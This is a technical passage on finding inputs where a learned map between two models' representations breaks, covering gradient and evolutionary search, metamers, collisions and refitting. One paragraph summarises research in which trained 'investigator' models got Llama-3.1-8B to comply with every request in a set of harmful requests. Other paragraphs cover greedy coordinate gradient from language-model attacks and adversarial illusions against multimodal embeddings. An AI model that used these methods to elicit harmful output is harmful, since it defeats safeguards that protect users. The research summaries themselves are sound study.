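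For an affine map, J_T is the matrix M. Backpropagation computes the product without forming the Jacobians, so each gradient takes roughly one forward and one backward pass through each model.

The J_g term is easy to leave out, because ordinary training treats the target's output as a constant. Leaving it out can make the search move in the wrong direction. Suppose the input is a single number x, the error r is currently 1, and raising x by one unit raises the translated value by 3 and the target's value by 4. The full gradient is 2(3 − 4)(1) = −2, so the search should lower x. Without J_g, the gradient appears to be 2(3)(1) = 6, so the search raises x and the disagreement shrinks.

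In *AdvFunMatch*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a small student classifier to imitate a larger teacher, and searched near each training image for the input with the largest KL divergence between the two models' outputs. Letting the gradient pass through both the teacher and the student produced substantially larger divergences than using the student's gradient alone. With the full gradient, two steps of search found larger divergences than ten steps of the standard attacks they compared it with.

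Those standard attacks search for ordinary adversarial examples, which push a classifier away from the correct label. Wu and colleagues show why these are poor substitutes for inputs chosen to make two models disagree. In one of their examples, an adversarial image moved both the student and the teacher away from the correct class, but their outputs still largely matched. An image built to maximise the mismatch made their outputs diverge. An off-the-shelf attack on the source model may also fool the target in the same way, in which case the map can still be accurate on that input.

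To keep the input within the allowed set, one projects it back after each step:

x ← Π(x + η · sign(∇D(x))).

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the step size η. The projection Π then clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its starting value or outside the valid range of brightness. Wu and colleagues took two steps of 8/255 of the brightness range, though ten steps of 2/255 are more common.

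A search that starts at an anchor the map fits perfectly never moves, because r and its gradient are both zero there. Adding a small random displacement to the starting point solves this. From other starting points, the search can stop at a local maximum, an input where no small allowed change increases the disagreement, even though the disagreement is larger at some distant input.

The usual remedy is to restart the search from many random points and keep the largest error found. If each start has a 10% chance of leading to the highest peak, 29 starts give a 95% chance of finding it. But nobody knows this percentage in advance, and even if many starts end at the same value, they may all have missed a narrower, higher peak. The largest error found is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error, and a search that finds no large error is only weak evidence that the map is reliable.

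### What unconstrained search finds

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, used gradient ascent to find images that two classifiers label differently. To make model A answer 7 and model B answer 3, they started from random noise and maximised

min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 7. Taking the minimum means that the score is high only if all four conditions hold. They ran the search for all 90 ordered pairs of digits and all 36 pairs of nine models, and accepted images that scored at least 0.75. Some searches never got that far. They couldn't succeed if, for instance, two models assigned exactly the same images to both digits.

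When both models were ordinary classifiers, people usually could not see a digit in the images the search produced. Training one of the classifiers on pictures of things besides digits did not prevent this. When one model was a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like, the search almost always produced a recognisable digit. The kind of failure a search finds therefore depends on the models as well as the map. An unrestricted search that starts from noise will probably return more noise if both models are ordinary image classifiers.

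A generator can keep the search among realistic inputs. If G turns a code z into an image, the chain rule gives the gradient for the code as J_Gᵀ∇D(G(z)), so the search can adjust the code instead of the pixels. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, did this with a three-dimensional face model. They compared six networks with the same architecture but different training, and looked for sets of faces for which the networks predicted different patterns of similarity. To keep the faces plausible, they kept every number in the code within two standard deviations of the average face.

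They then asked people to judge how similar the faces were. No network predicted the judgements significantly better than all the others when the faces were chosen at random or to cover the full range of similarity. With the optimised faces, one network was significantly better than the other five, and a second set optimised from a different random start gave the same result. A targeted search can therefore reveal differences that don't show up with random or even carefully varied test sets. The team calls its faces "optimized" rather than "optimal" because local search doesn't guarantee the best possible set.

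### Searching without gradients

Gradient ascent requires access to the internals of both models, and every step from the code to the disagreement must be differentiable. An evolutionary search requires only the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, so it can be used even when the target is available only through a paid interface.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a method, called Stretch-and-Squeeze. It searches over the inputs to an image generator, which are codes of 4,096 numbers. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES draws a batch of codes from a normal distribution, and the method scores the resulting images. CMA-ES then shifts the distribution towards the codes that scored best and widens it in the directions that improved the scores.

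The method searches for images that "stretch" the representation at one stage of a network as far as possible from that of a reference image, while "squeezing" the change at another stage towards zero. These two objectives conflict, so the method keeps the images that no other image beats on both.

Tausani and colleagues used this method in two ways on an image classifier. First, they looked for images that differed greatly from the reference in their pixels but still activated the same output unit. These images lowered the unit's activation by 34% on average, so the search only partly preserved it. They also looked for images that stayed close to the reference but silenced the unit, and these lowered its activation by 111%, to slightly below zero.

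The earlier work applied this method within single networks, but it would also suit a map between two models. One would search for changes to an input that barely move the source model's representation but move the target model's as far as possible. This would find collisions, which are pairs of inputs that the source represents alike and the target represents differently. No map can translate both inputs correctly, because it receives the same vector for each.

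### Searching over text

Text consists of discrete tokens, so one can't change a prompt by a small amount. The gradient can still suggest which tokens to replace. Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding. Replacing token a with token b at position i changes the disagreement by approximately

(e_b − e_a)ᵀ ∂D/∂eᵢ,

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and ∂D/∂eᵢ is the gradient at that position. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is rough, because a replacement is not a small change, so one runs the models on a shortlist of promising replacements and keeps the one that actually does best. This is the greedy coordinate gradient method, which comes from research on attacking language models.

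The method tends to produce gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore added a reward for fluency. Applied to disagreement, their approach would maximise

D(x) + (λ/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th of the prompt's n tokens, and λ sets the importance of fluency. Running the search with several values of λ gives a range of prompts, from natural ones with modest disagreement to strange ones with more. They used the method to activate single neurons and also arbitrary directions in a model's activation space. The second use is close to what a search for mapping errors needs, since such an error is also a direction in that space.

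Unlike these single-model methods, a search across two models has to handle two tokenizers. Llama and Qwen divide text differently, so replacing one Llama token may change several Qwen tokens, and no single token gradient covers both models. A workable compromise is to use one model's gradient to propose replacements, convert each candidate back to text, and run both models on it to measure the true disagreement. Some proposals will be poor, as in the example where the search ignored J_g, but the search can discard them after this measurement.

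Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, looked for pairs of sentences where two language models disagreed about which was likelier. They compared nine models, from simple word-frequency counts to GPT-2. On random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit, the models mostly agreed and were about equally good at predicting which sentence people would choose. When the researchers instead selected the pairs from the same source that the models disagreed on most, the models differed clearly in how well they predicted human choices. GPT-2, for example, strongly preferred "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while another model, ELECTRA, and all ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust.

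They then constructed sentences by replacing one word at a time. To make GPT-2 and ELECTRA disagree, the search lowered a sentence's probability under GPT-2 without lowering it under ELECTRA. For example, it turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". Constructed sentences separated the models even more clearly than selected ones. But people consistently preferred the original sentences, even when the stronger models assigned the constructed ones at least as high a probability. A fluency limit based on a language model can therefore accept text that readers find unnatural.

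Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, examined the trade-off between fluency and effect on 715 tasks. One task was to edit a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that the model would call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The search produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense. They also observed that replacing one token at a time can get stuck, because a better prompt may require several changes that only help together. To address this, they had a language model occasionally rewrite the best prompts, or kept the most effective tokens and had a second model fill in the rest. Both methods improved the trade-off.

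Strange prompts, like noise, may be poor anchors for the map. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that optimised prompts consist mostly of punctuation and nouns, and that their tokens are rarer in the training data. They could clearly distinguish these prompts from natural text using a small subset of a model's activations.

A different approach is to train a language model to write the prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigator" models to find prompts that lead a given model to a chosen response. The training had three stages:

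1. They collected ordinary prompts and the model's responses, and trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the response.
2. The investigator proposed several prompts for each desired response, and further training favoured those that made the response more likely.
3. They repeated the second stage with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

The third stage was needed because some investigators settled on a single trick, asking the model to repeat the desired text. Under the penalty, later versions used other strategies, such as opening with a list of topics or a summary that led naturally into the text. The resulting investigators got Llama-3.1-8B to comply with every request in a subset of a standard set of harmful requests.

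To search for mapping failures, one would reward the investigator for the measured disagreement. This requires no gradient through either model, so it doesn't matter that their tokens differ. The prompts should be fluent because a language model writes them. The penalty would be at least as important as it was for Li and colleagues, because without it the investigator might find one weakness of the map and return many variations on it, all of which would make nearly the same anchor.

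### Tests of learned correspondences on constructed inputs

Several experiments have tested learned links between two systems on inputs optimised to produce a chosen output. The search described so far looks for the largest disagreement instead, but these experiments still give some idea of how well such links remain accurate on optimised inputs.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked models that place images, sounds and text in one shared space, where a picture of a dog should lie near the sound of barking. By changing an image or recording very slightly, they could move its embedding closer to any text they chose than matching pairs normally are to each other. On classification tasks with two such models, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. They also attacked Amazon's Titan, whose internals are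 not public, by building altered images on open models and then improving them with a random search that used only Titan's outputs. This attack succeeded on 42% of the images.

Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, measured the effect on ImageBind. The alteration reduced the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the original image's embedding from 1 to 0.11, and raised the similarity to the attacker's text from 0.09 to 0.72. Passing the altered images through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, brought the similarity to the original back up to 0.82 and lowered the similarity to the attacker's text to 0.12.

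These models learned their shared space by training on matched pairs, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a map fitted between finished models, but the mechanism does. If a tiny change to an image moves f(x) a long way but leaves g(x) where it was, a map that is accurate on ordinary images will correctly translate the wrong vector, and its output will be far from g(x). Passing a mined image through an autoencoder is also a useful check. If the disagreement disappears, the failure probably came from a fine pattern of pixels and not from what the picture shows.

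Neuroscientists have tested fitted maps more directly, using maps from image networks to brains. Ridge maps of this kind can fail even on inputs that were not optimised to break them. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (2024) reports that maps from several networks to neurons in macaque visual cortex became less accurate on images whose contrast, saturation or other simple attributes were higher than in the images used for fitting.

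In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) fitted a ridge map from an image network to human brain scans. They used gradient ascent through the network and the map to create images that should strongly activate a chosen brain region, then showed the images to people in a scanner. In four of the five regions, the images made for that region activated it more than images made for other regions did. The evidence is thin, because the experiment had only two participants and the difference was significant in three regions for one and in one region for the other.

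The most informative test is in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), which reports six two-day experiments with three monkeys. On the first day of each, the researchers recorded about ten sites in a macaque's visual cortex while the animal looked at natural images. Overnight, they fitted a regression from an image network to those sites and used it to design subtle changes to new images that should shift the neurons' activity in a chosen direction. On the second day, they showed the animal the altered images and measured the result.

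The map was good at predicting which directions would be easy or hard to shift, but it overestimated the size of the shifts. In simulations, the average predicted shift was about 4 to 10 standard deviations, depending on the direction. In the animals, shifts in general directions were typically 2.7 standard deviations. Unwanted changes in other directions were also larger than predicted.

Optimising an input through a map can be expected to produce some overestimation. The predicted response is the true response plus the map's error, so an input chosen for its high predicted response will tend to have a high error too. The search by Gaziv and colleagues favoured inputs whose responses the map overestimated, even though they were not looking for the map's errors. The prediction at an optimised input is therefore much less reliable than the map's average accuracy suggests, and only measuring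 the target's response can show how much less.

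## Why does the map fail on a given input, and can another anchor repair it?

A search for disagreement finds an input on which the map fails, but it doesn't reveal the reason. There are four main causes:

- The anchors never covered some direction of the source representation.
- The true relation between the two representations is more complex than the chosen kind of map.
- The source has discarded information that the target keeps.
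- The input drives the target into a state it never reaches on ordinary inputs.

Adding another anchor reliably repairs the map only when a gap in coverage caused the failure. In other cases, refitting may barely reduce the error, or may move the failure to inputs that the old map translated well.

### A direction the anchors never covered

Suppose the source's representation has two coordinates and the target's has one, equal to the source's first coordinate plus twice its second. The map is a ridge regression with λ = 1 and no offset, fitted on 100 anchors, half with the source representation (1, 0) and half with (−1, 0). The second coordinate is zero on every anchor, so the anchors carry no information about it, and the penalty sets its coefficient to 0. The first coordinate's coefficient is 0.99. On a new input with f(x) = (1, 3), the correct value is 7, but the map predicts 0.99.

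For ridge regression, one can calculate in advance how much an extra anchor will help. The leverage of an input is

lev(x) = f(x)ᵀ (F Fᵀ + λI)⁻¹ f(x),

where the columns of F are the source representations of the existing anchors. It is large when the anchors hardly vary in the direction of f(x). Adding x as an anchor and refitting divides the error on x by exactly 1 + lev(x).

In the example, F Fᵀ + λI is diagonal with entries 101 and 1, so the leverage is 1/101 + 9/1 ≈ 9.01. Refitting cuts the error on x from 6.01 to 0.60. It also reduces the error on other inputs that use the second coordinate, such as from 3.99 to 0.39 for an input with the representation (1, −2).

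To test for this cause, one can therefore check whether x has much higher leverage than ordinary inputs. Leverage doesn't depend on g(x), so one can compute it without running the target model. A nonlinear map has no such formula, but one can refit it on several random subsets of the anchors and see whether the predictions for x vary widely.

Adding an input as an anchor lowers the error on that input whatever caused the failure, so confirming the repair requires other inputs of the same kind that were not used as anchors. A single anchor can fill only one missing direction of a linear map, so a gap that spans several directions takes several rounds.

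### A relation the map cannot express

Suppose the source model represents each input as a single number v between −1 and 1, and the target model represents it as v². The map is affine, so its graph is a straight line. With anchors at v = −1 and v = 0, the line T(v) = −v fits both perfectly, but at v = 1 it predicts −1 instead of 1, an error of 2.

Adding the input at 1 and refitting by least squares gives the flat line T(v) = 2/3. The errors at −1 and 1 are now 1/3. The largest error has shrunk to 2/3, but it has moved to 0, where the old map was exactly right.

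No choice of anchors can bring an affine map's worst-case error below 1/2. A straight line's height at 0 is the average of its heights at −1 and 1, where the correct value is 1. If the line is off by less than 1/2 at both of those points, its height at 0 is more than 1/2, but the correct value there is 0. The flat line T(v) = 1/2 has a worst-case error of exactly 1/2. A map that also has a v² term can have no error.

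One can test for this cause by keeping the anchors and changing the map. A curve is nearly straight close up, so one can fit a separate affine map using only anchors whose source representations are close to f(x), leaving out x itself. If this local map predicts g(x) well and the original doesn't, the source representation contains the necessary information and the form of the original map caused the failure. When there are too few anchors nearby, one can instead fit a small neural network on all the anchors. If the richer map also fails, this is weaker evidence against this cause, because the richer map may need more anchors.

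### Information the source has discarded

Suppose the source model ignores colour and the target model doesn't. A red apple and a green apple are then a collision, meaning that they have the same source representation but different target representations. Any map must give both apples the same output, so the distance between their target representations sets a minimum for the larger of its two errors.

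To prove this, let f(x) = f(x′) = v. The map's output is the same point T(v) for both inputs. By the triangle inequality,

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − T(v)‖ + ‖T(v) − g(x′)‖.

The terms on the right are the map's errors on x and x′. At least one of them must be half the left-hand side or more, so

larger error ≥ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / 2.

The proof holds for any anchors and any kind of map. If the two apples are 10 apart in the target, every map has an error of at least 5 on one of them. With only the red apple as an anchor, a flexible map could translate it perfectly and have an error of 10 on the green one. Adding the green apple as an anchor would move the least-squares prediction to the midpoint, with an error of 5 on each. More anchors could not bring the larger of the two errors below 5.

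Exact collisions are rarer than near-collisions, in which the source representations differ slightly. Let d be the distance between f(x) and f(x′), and D the distance between g(x) and g(x′). Let L bound how fast the map can change, so that ‖T(u) − T(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v. For an affine map, L is the largest singular value of M. Going from g(x) to g(x′) by way of T(f(x)) and T(f(x′)) gives

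D ≤ (error on x) + L d + (error on x′),

and therefore

larger error ≥ (D − L d) / 2.

With D = 10, d = 0.5 and L = 4, the larger error is at least (10 − 2)/2 = 4. With L = 20, the bound is zero, so a steeper map might translate both inputs correctly. It would also magnify noise, because any irrelevant difference of 0.5 in the same direction would move the output by 10.

The test is to look for a partner input, whose source representation is close to f(x) but whose target representation is far from g(x). In a collection, one can take the inputs whose source representations are closest to f(x) and check their target representations. For images, a search such as Stretch-and-Squeeze can also construct a partner. One partner with a positive bound proves that no anchor can fix both inputs for any map with that L, but failing to find a partner is inconclusive.

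### A state the target never normally reaches

In the earlier example, the 100 anchors are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the target's values are 1 and −1. Suppose a prompt that repeats one word hundreds of times has the same source representation as ordinary inputs at (1, 0), but its target value is 50. Its leverage is only 0.01, so refitting on it reduces its error only from 49.0 to 48.5. The refit also raises the error on ordinary inputs at (1, 0) from 0.01 to 0.47.

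A suitable test is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

(g(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g(x) − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the target's representations on ordinary inputs. This measures how far g(x) lies from the mean, relative to the normal variation in each direction. A value far above those of held-out ordinary inputs indicates an abnormal state. It is sensible to run this test first, because the other three treat g(x) as a value worth predicting. The strange prompt would also count as a collision with the ordinary inputs at (1, 0), but looking for a better source layer would be a poor use of time if nobody needs to translate it.

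| Cause | Another anchor | Richer map | Another source layer | Narrower set of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered direction | Yes | No, it has more coefficients to determine | Rarely | Only if users don't need those inputs |
| Relation too complex | Only down to the error floor | Yes | Sometimes, if the relation is simpler there | Yes, if the relation is nearly linear on the smaller set |
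| Discarded information | No | Only for near-collisions | Yes, if the layer keeps the information | Yes, if it excludes one input of each pair |
| Abnormal target state | Usually harmful | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |

When the source layer has discarded information the map needs, the usual choice of new anchor is an earlier layer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that later stages of a feedforward network can't recover a difference that an earlier stage has removed. But a map from an earlier layer must reproduce more of the processing that the source's later layers would have done, so it may need to be more complex.

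### Evidence of collisions in image and graph networks

A counting argument suggests that images should have many collisions. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, while the last representation of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048. So around any photograph there are at least 148,480 independent directions in which a very small change leaves the representation essentially unchanged.

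Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give the general number of such directions as n − r, where n is the number of values in the input and r is the rank of the network's Jacobian. A direction produces a collision only if the target responds to it, so the change Δ must satisfy J_f Δ = 0 and J_g Δ ≠ 0, where J_f and J_g are the Jacobians of the source and the target.

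Xu and colleagues also constructed inputs of this kind for graph networks, which classify each node of a graph from its own features and those of its neighbours. They started from random features and adjusted them until the first layer's activations matched those for the real features. For a standard graph network on the dataset Cora, the constructed features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the real ones, but the network gave 96% of the nodes the same label. They could not do the same by varying the connections between nodes. The constructed graphs had almost the same structure as the real ones, and the labels still matched for only about 80% of nodes. These networks had therefore discarded much more information about the features than about the connections.

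The most thorough experiments on images are those of Feather and colleagues. They constructed "model metamers", inputs that differ from a natural image or sound but produce nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network. They took 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories. For each one, they started from random noise and ran 24,000 steps of gradient descent on the pixels to minimise

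‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A and A′ are the activations for the photograph and the constructed image. They kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's more closely than chance would explain, judged by three measures and a comparison with a million random pairs of images. The network also had to give both images the same label.

They then showed people each image for 300 milliseconds and asked them to choose among the 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, people's accuracy fell as the matched stage got deeper, nearly reaching the chance level of 1 in 16 at the last stages. Many of the late-stage images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two networks for recognising spoken words.

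The more relevant test for a map between models was whether other networks recognised the metamers, and they generally did not recognise those from late stages of a standard ResNet-50. A network computes its label from its representation, so if a second network labels a photograph correctly but the metamer wrongly, it must represent the two differently. The pair is then a near-collision for a map from the first network to the second. People and other networks also tended to recognise the same metamers, which suggests that the failures came mainly from peculiarities of the network that generated the metamers.

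*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a score for pairs of networks, called STIR. For a set of images X, they constructed a second set X′ whose representations in the source are almost identical to those of X. STIR is the CKA similarity between the target's representations of X and X′, so it is close to 1 if the target also represents the matched images similarly. For a worst-case version, they constructed X′ to keep the source's representation fixed while moving the target's as far as possible.

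They trained pairs of small ResNets on CIFAR-10, an image benchmark with ten classes. Some networks were trained adversarially, meaning on images altered to cause mistakes. The table shows CKA on ordinary images alongside STIR. The last column gives the share of constructed images that both networks label the same way.

| Source → target | CKA | STIR | Worst-case STIR | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
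| Standard → standard | 0.97 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.06–0.09 | 35–52% |
| Adversarially trained → adversarially trained | 0.94 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.08–0.10 | 89–90% |
| Standard → adversarially trained | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Adversarially trained → standard | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 56% |

Translating between the two standard networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, may be harder than their CKA of 0.97 suggests, because their low STIR means that one network represents many inputs alike that the other represents differently. The direction of translation also matters. A standard source loses more of what an adversarially trained target keeps than an adversarially trained source loses of what a standard target keeps. For standard networks, STIR was lower at later layers, which supports using an earlier source layer.

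Another remedy is to join the representations of several source models into one vector. Two inputs can then collide only if they collide in every source. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, give indirect evidence that this would help. They optimised each metamer against several networks in turn, ten steps at a time, for 40,000 steps. On average, other networks recognised 42% of the metamers from late layers, compared with less than 20% in most of their earlier experiments. Groups of convolutional networks gave more recognisable late-layer metamers than single networks, but groups of standard transformers still failed to produce recognisable ones.

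Restricting the allowed inputs to a collection of photographs should remove many of the collisions, because most of these constructed images would never appear in one, but allowing small perturbations of those photographs would let many collisions remain. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated photographs and altered the first until a standard network represented it almost exactly like the second. The altered photograph still looked nearly identical to the original. A target model that the same alteration doesn't fool would represent the altered photograph and the second one very differently.

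### Near-collisions in language models

Text is different because prompts are discrete. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer language model almost surely gives every prompt a different last-token representation. For two fixed prompts, the distance between their representations is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, and the paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore give the two prompts different representations with probability one, and gradient descent preserves this.

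They also compared 100,000 prompts with one another in several models, about 5 billion comparisons per model, and found no collisions. An exact translation from a source model without collisions to any target therefore exists in principle. But the map might have to be extremely steep, so the near-collision bound is the useful one for text.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. Suppose, for illustration, that the target's representations of the closest pair at each layer are 10 apart. A map that translates both prompts exactly then needs a Lipschitz constant L of at least 10,000 at the first layer, 78 at the middle and 16 at the last. With L = 4, the larger of the two prompts' errors at the middle layer would be at least (10 − 0.5)/2 ≈ 4.7. If the target's representations of the pair are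 also close, the near-collision is harmless.

These distances grow with depth, probably because the vector at the last token initially reflects mostly that token and takes in the rest of the prompt through attention at later layers. An earlier layer is therefore not automatically better for text. The rule that lost differences can't return applies to all the activations at a stage, but the map uses only one token's. Much of the growth is also a change of scale. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found that the separation between prompts in Llama and Qwen models was roughly constant across layers after correcting for the length of the vectors. Giving the map several layers or token positions is therefore safer than moving to an earlier or later layer.

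Several kinds of text are more likely to cause near-collisions:

- **Long prompts.** von Strauss found that the hardest pairs of prompts lie closer together as prompts get longer. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) reports an extreme case in Gemma 7B, where the representations of different sequences of repeated digits became almost identical at a length of about 50.
- **Interchangeable tokens.** *TIDE* (2026) compared pairs such as "their" and "there" in matching sentences. In a Llama-type model with 1 billion parameters, the average distance between their representations was close to zero through most layers. For pairs of numbers, it remained small even at the last layers.
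- **Heavily compressed activations.** von Strauss found a few exact collisions after rounding activations to 4 bits, but none at 8 bits. Someone who stores source representations at 4 bits to save space could therefore create collisions that the model itself doesn't have.

A high cosine similarity alone does not show a harmful near-collision. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.99 between a language model's representations of "wife" and "brother", even though the model continues sentences about them differently. Three shared directions accounted for 86% of the variance among such words, and the distinction lay in the remaining directions. A linear map can amplify those remaining directions if the anchors include enough examples that differ in them.

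Restricting the allowed inputs also helps with text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a model's outputs are almost certainly unique within a finite dataset, but an input generated freely to match an output need not resemble the original. For a fixed archive, we can measure the closest pairs and calculate the bound for each.

### Does adversarial training remove collisions?

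Adversarial training removes many collisions in image networks, but not the worst ones. In an adversarially trained network, Engstrom and colleagues could no longer match one photograph's representation by slightly altering another photograph. They had to change the second photograph substantially, and it came to resemble the first.

Feather and colleagues found that people recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained vision networks significantly better than those from standard networks. Other networks also recognised them better, so the training seems to remove some of the peculiarities that cause collisions. Training on random alterations of the same size did not have this benefit. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, metamers from those that resisted attacks better were not significantly easier to recognise,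 so a network's robustness score is a poor guide to how many collisions it has.

Nanda and colleagues' results show a similar limit. Adversarial training raised STIR from about 0.6 to 0.93, but the worst-case version stayed at or below 0.10, so a low average rate of collisions doesn't imply a low worst-case error when the search can use any image. STIR was only around 0.5 between networks trained with different adversarial methods, even though their accuracy and robustness were similar. Someone translating between two finished models also can't retrain the source, and can only choose a more robust one if it exists.

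Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, report a result that seems to conflict with these gains. They compared ImageNet classifiers trained to resist increasingly large alterations to images. On ordinary images, more robust networks had more similar representations by four measures, but their predicted labels agreed less often. On images constructed to match one network's representation, the labels agreed more often as robustness increased, which is consistent with fewer collisions. Networks trained on two smaller datasets did not consistently show the gain in similarity on ordinary images.

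Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement over labels to the networks' final classification layers. Two robust networks' representations were not substantially less similar on images where the networks disagreed than on images where they agreed. When the researchers replaced the classification layers with newly trained ones, agreement rose above that of the original networks, both robust and standard, except in pairs involving one weak model.

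Two models can therefore have similar representations and still predict different labels. Stitching doesn't count this against the map, because it passes both T(f(x)) and g(x) through the target's classification layer. Comparing the source's label with the target's would count disagreements that come from the classification layers rather than the map.

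## When must adding the worst input and refitting converge?

The procedure must end with a perfect map if the relation between the two representations is exactly linear and each refit matches every anchor. If no map of the chosen kind fits every input, the procedure can at best approach the error floor, the smallest worst-case error that any such map can reach. Whether it gets there depends on the fitting method, how thorough the search is, and whether old anchors are kept.

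### An exactly linear relation

Suppose g(x) = A f(x) for every allowed input, where A is an unknown matrix, and each refit gives a linear map M that is exactly right on all the anchors. If the source representation of a new input x is a combination of the anchors' representations, f(x) = Σ cᵢ f(xᵢ), then

M f(x) = Σ cᵢ M f(xᵢ) = Σ cᵢ A f(xᵢ) = A f(x) = g(x),

so the map is right on x too. An input with any error must therefore lie outside the span of the anchors, which is the set of all such combinations. Adding it raises the dimension of the span by one. A layer with 4,096 coordinates leaves room for at most 4,096 such additions, so the procedure ends within 4,096 rounds with no error on any allowed input. An offset acts as one more coordinate that always equals 1, and allows one more round.

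Any input with an error is enough in this case, so the search doesn't have to find the worst one. Random anchors may also be enough, because 4,096 of them give a perfect map if their representations are linearly independent. Searching helps when few prompts use some direction of the source representation. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 does, random sampling needs about 10,000 prompts on average to cover that direction, while a successful search needs one round.

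The worst-case error can still rise before the procedure converges. Suppose the target's value is the sum of two source coordinates, the only allowed inputs have the source representations (3, 0) and (10, −10), and each fit uses the smallest coefficients that match the anchors. With no anchors, the fitted map is M = (0, 0) and the errors are 3 and 0. Adding the first input gives M = (1, 0), which is correct on that input but predicts 10 instead of 0 on the other, so the worst-case error rises from 3 to 10. Adding the second input gives M = (1, 1) and removes all error. A rise in the error after one refit is therefore only weak evidence that the procedure is failing.

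Both models are deterministic, so "noise" here means any part of g(x) that A f(x) leaves out. If this part never exceeds η in size, a map that fits every anchor exactly can have an error of up to η(1 + Σ|cᵢ|) on x. The coefficients cᵢ are large when x lies far beyond the anchors. For example, with one source coordinate and a single anchor at 0.1, noise of 0.05 at the anchor puts the slope off by 0.5 and the prediction at 10 off by 5. A search would probably pick an input like the one at 10, and refitting on it would determine the slope much better. But with noise, the error no longer reaches zero, and the limit of 4,096 rounds no longer applies.

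A ridge penalty prevents the map from fitting the anchors exactly. Adding an input and refitting divides the error on that input by 1 + lev(x), where lev(x) is the leverage defined earlier, so the search may return the same input several times. In the earlier example with a leverage of 9.01, bringing the error below 1% of its original value takes 11 copies of the input. Without noise, the error on any input is at most ‖A‖√(λ lev(x)), where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A, so the error still shrinks towards zero as anchors accumulate in every direction the inputs use.

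### A relation that no straight line fits

In the earlier example, a straight line had to map v to v². The table compares choices of anchors and fitting methods for the same problem, but now with v between 0 and 1.

| Anchors | Fitting method | Line | Worst-case error | Worst input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Through both anchors | v | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1/2, 1 | Smallest maximum error | v − 1/8 | 1/8 | 0, 1/2 and 1 |
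| 0, 1/2, 1 | Least squares | v − 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | Least squares | v − 1/8 | 1/8 | 0, 1/2 and 1 |
| 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | Least squares | (13v − 1)/14 | 0.144 | About 0.46 |
| 0, 1/2 | Through both anchors | v/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first line's error is largest at 1/2. Adding that input and refitting to minimise the maximum error halves the worst-case error to 1/8. No line can have a smaller worst-case error because, by the same averaging argument as before, a line that is off by less than 1/8 at both ends is off by more than 1/8 at 1/2.

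Least squares reduces the worst-case error only to 1/6 after the first addition, because it allows a larger error at 1/2 in exchange for smaller ones at the ends. The search returns 1/2 again, and adding the second copy reduces the worst-case error to 1/8, the floor. The error is now the same size at all three anchors. If the search picks 0 next, refitting raises the worst-case error to 0.144, so least squares can reach the floor without staying there.

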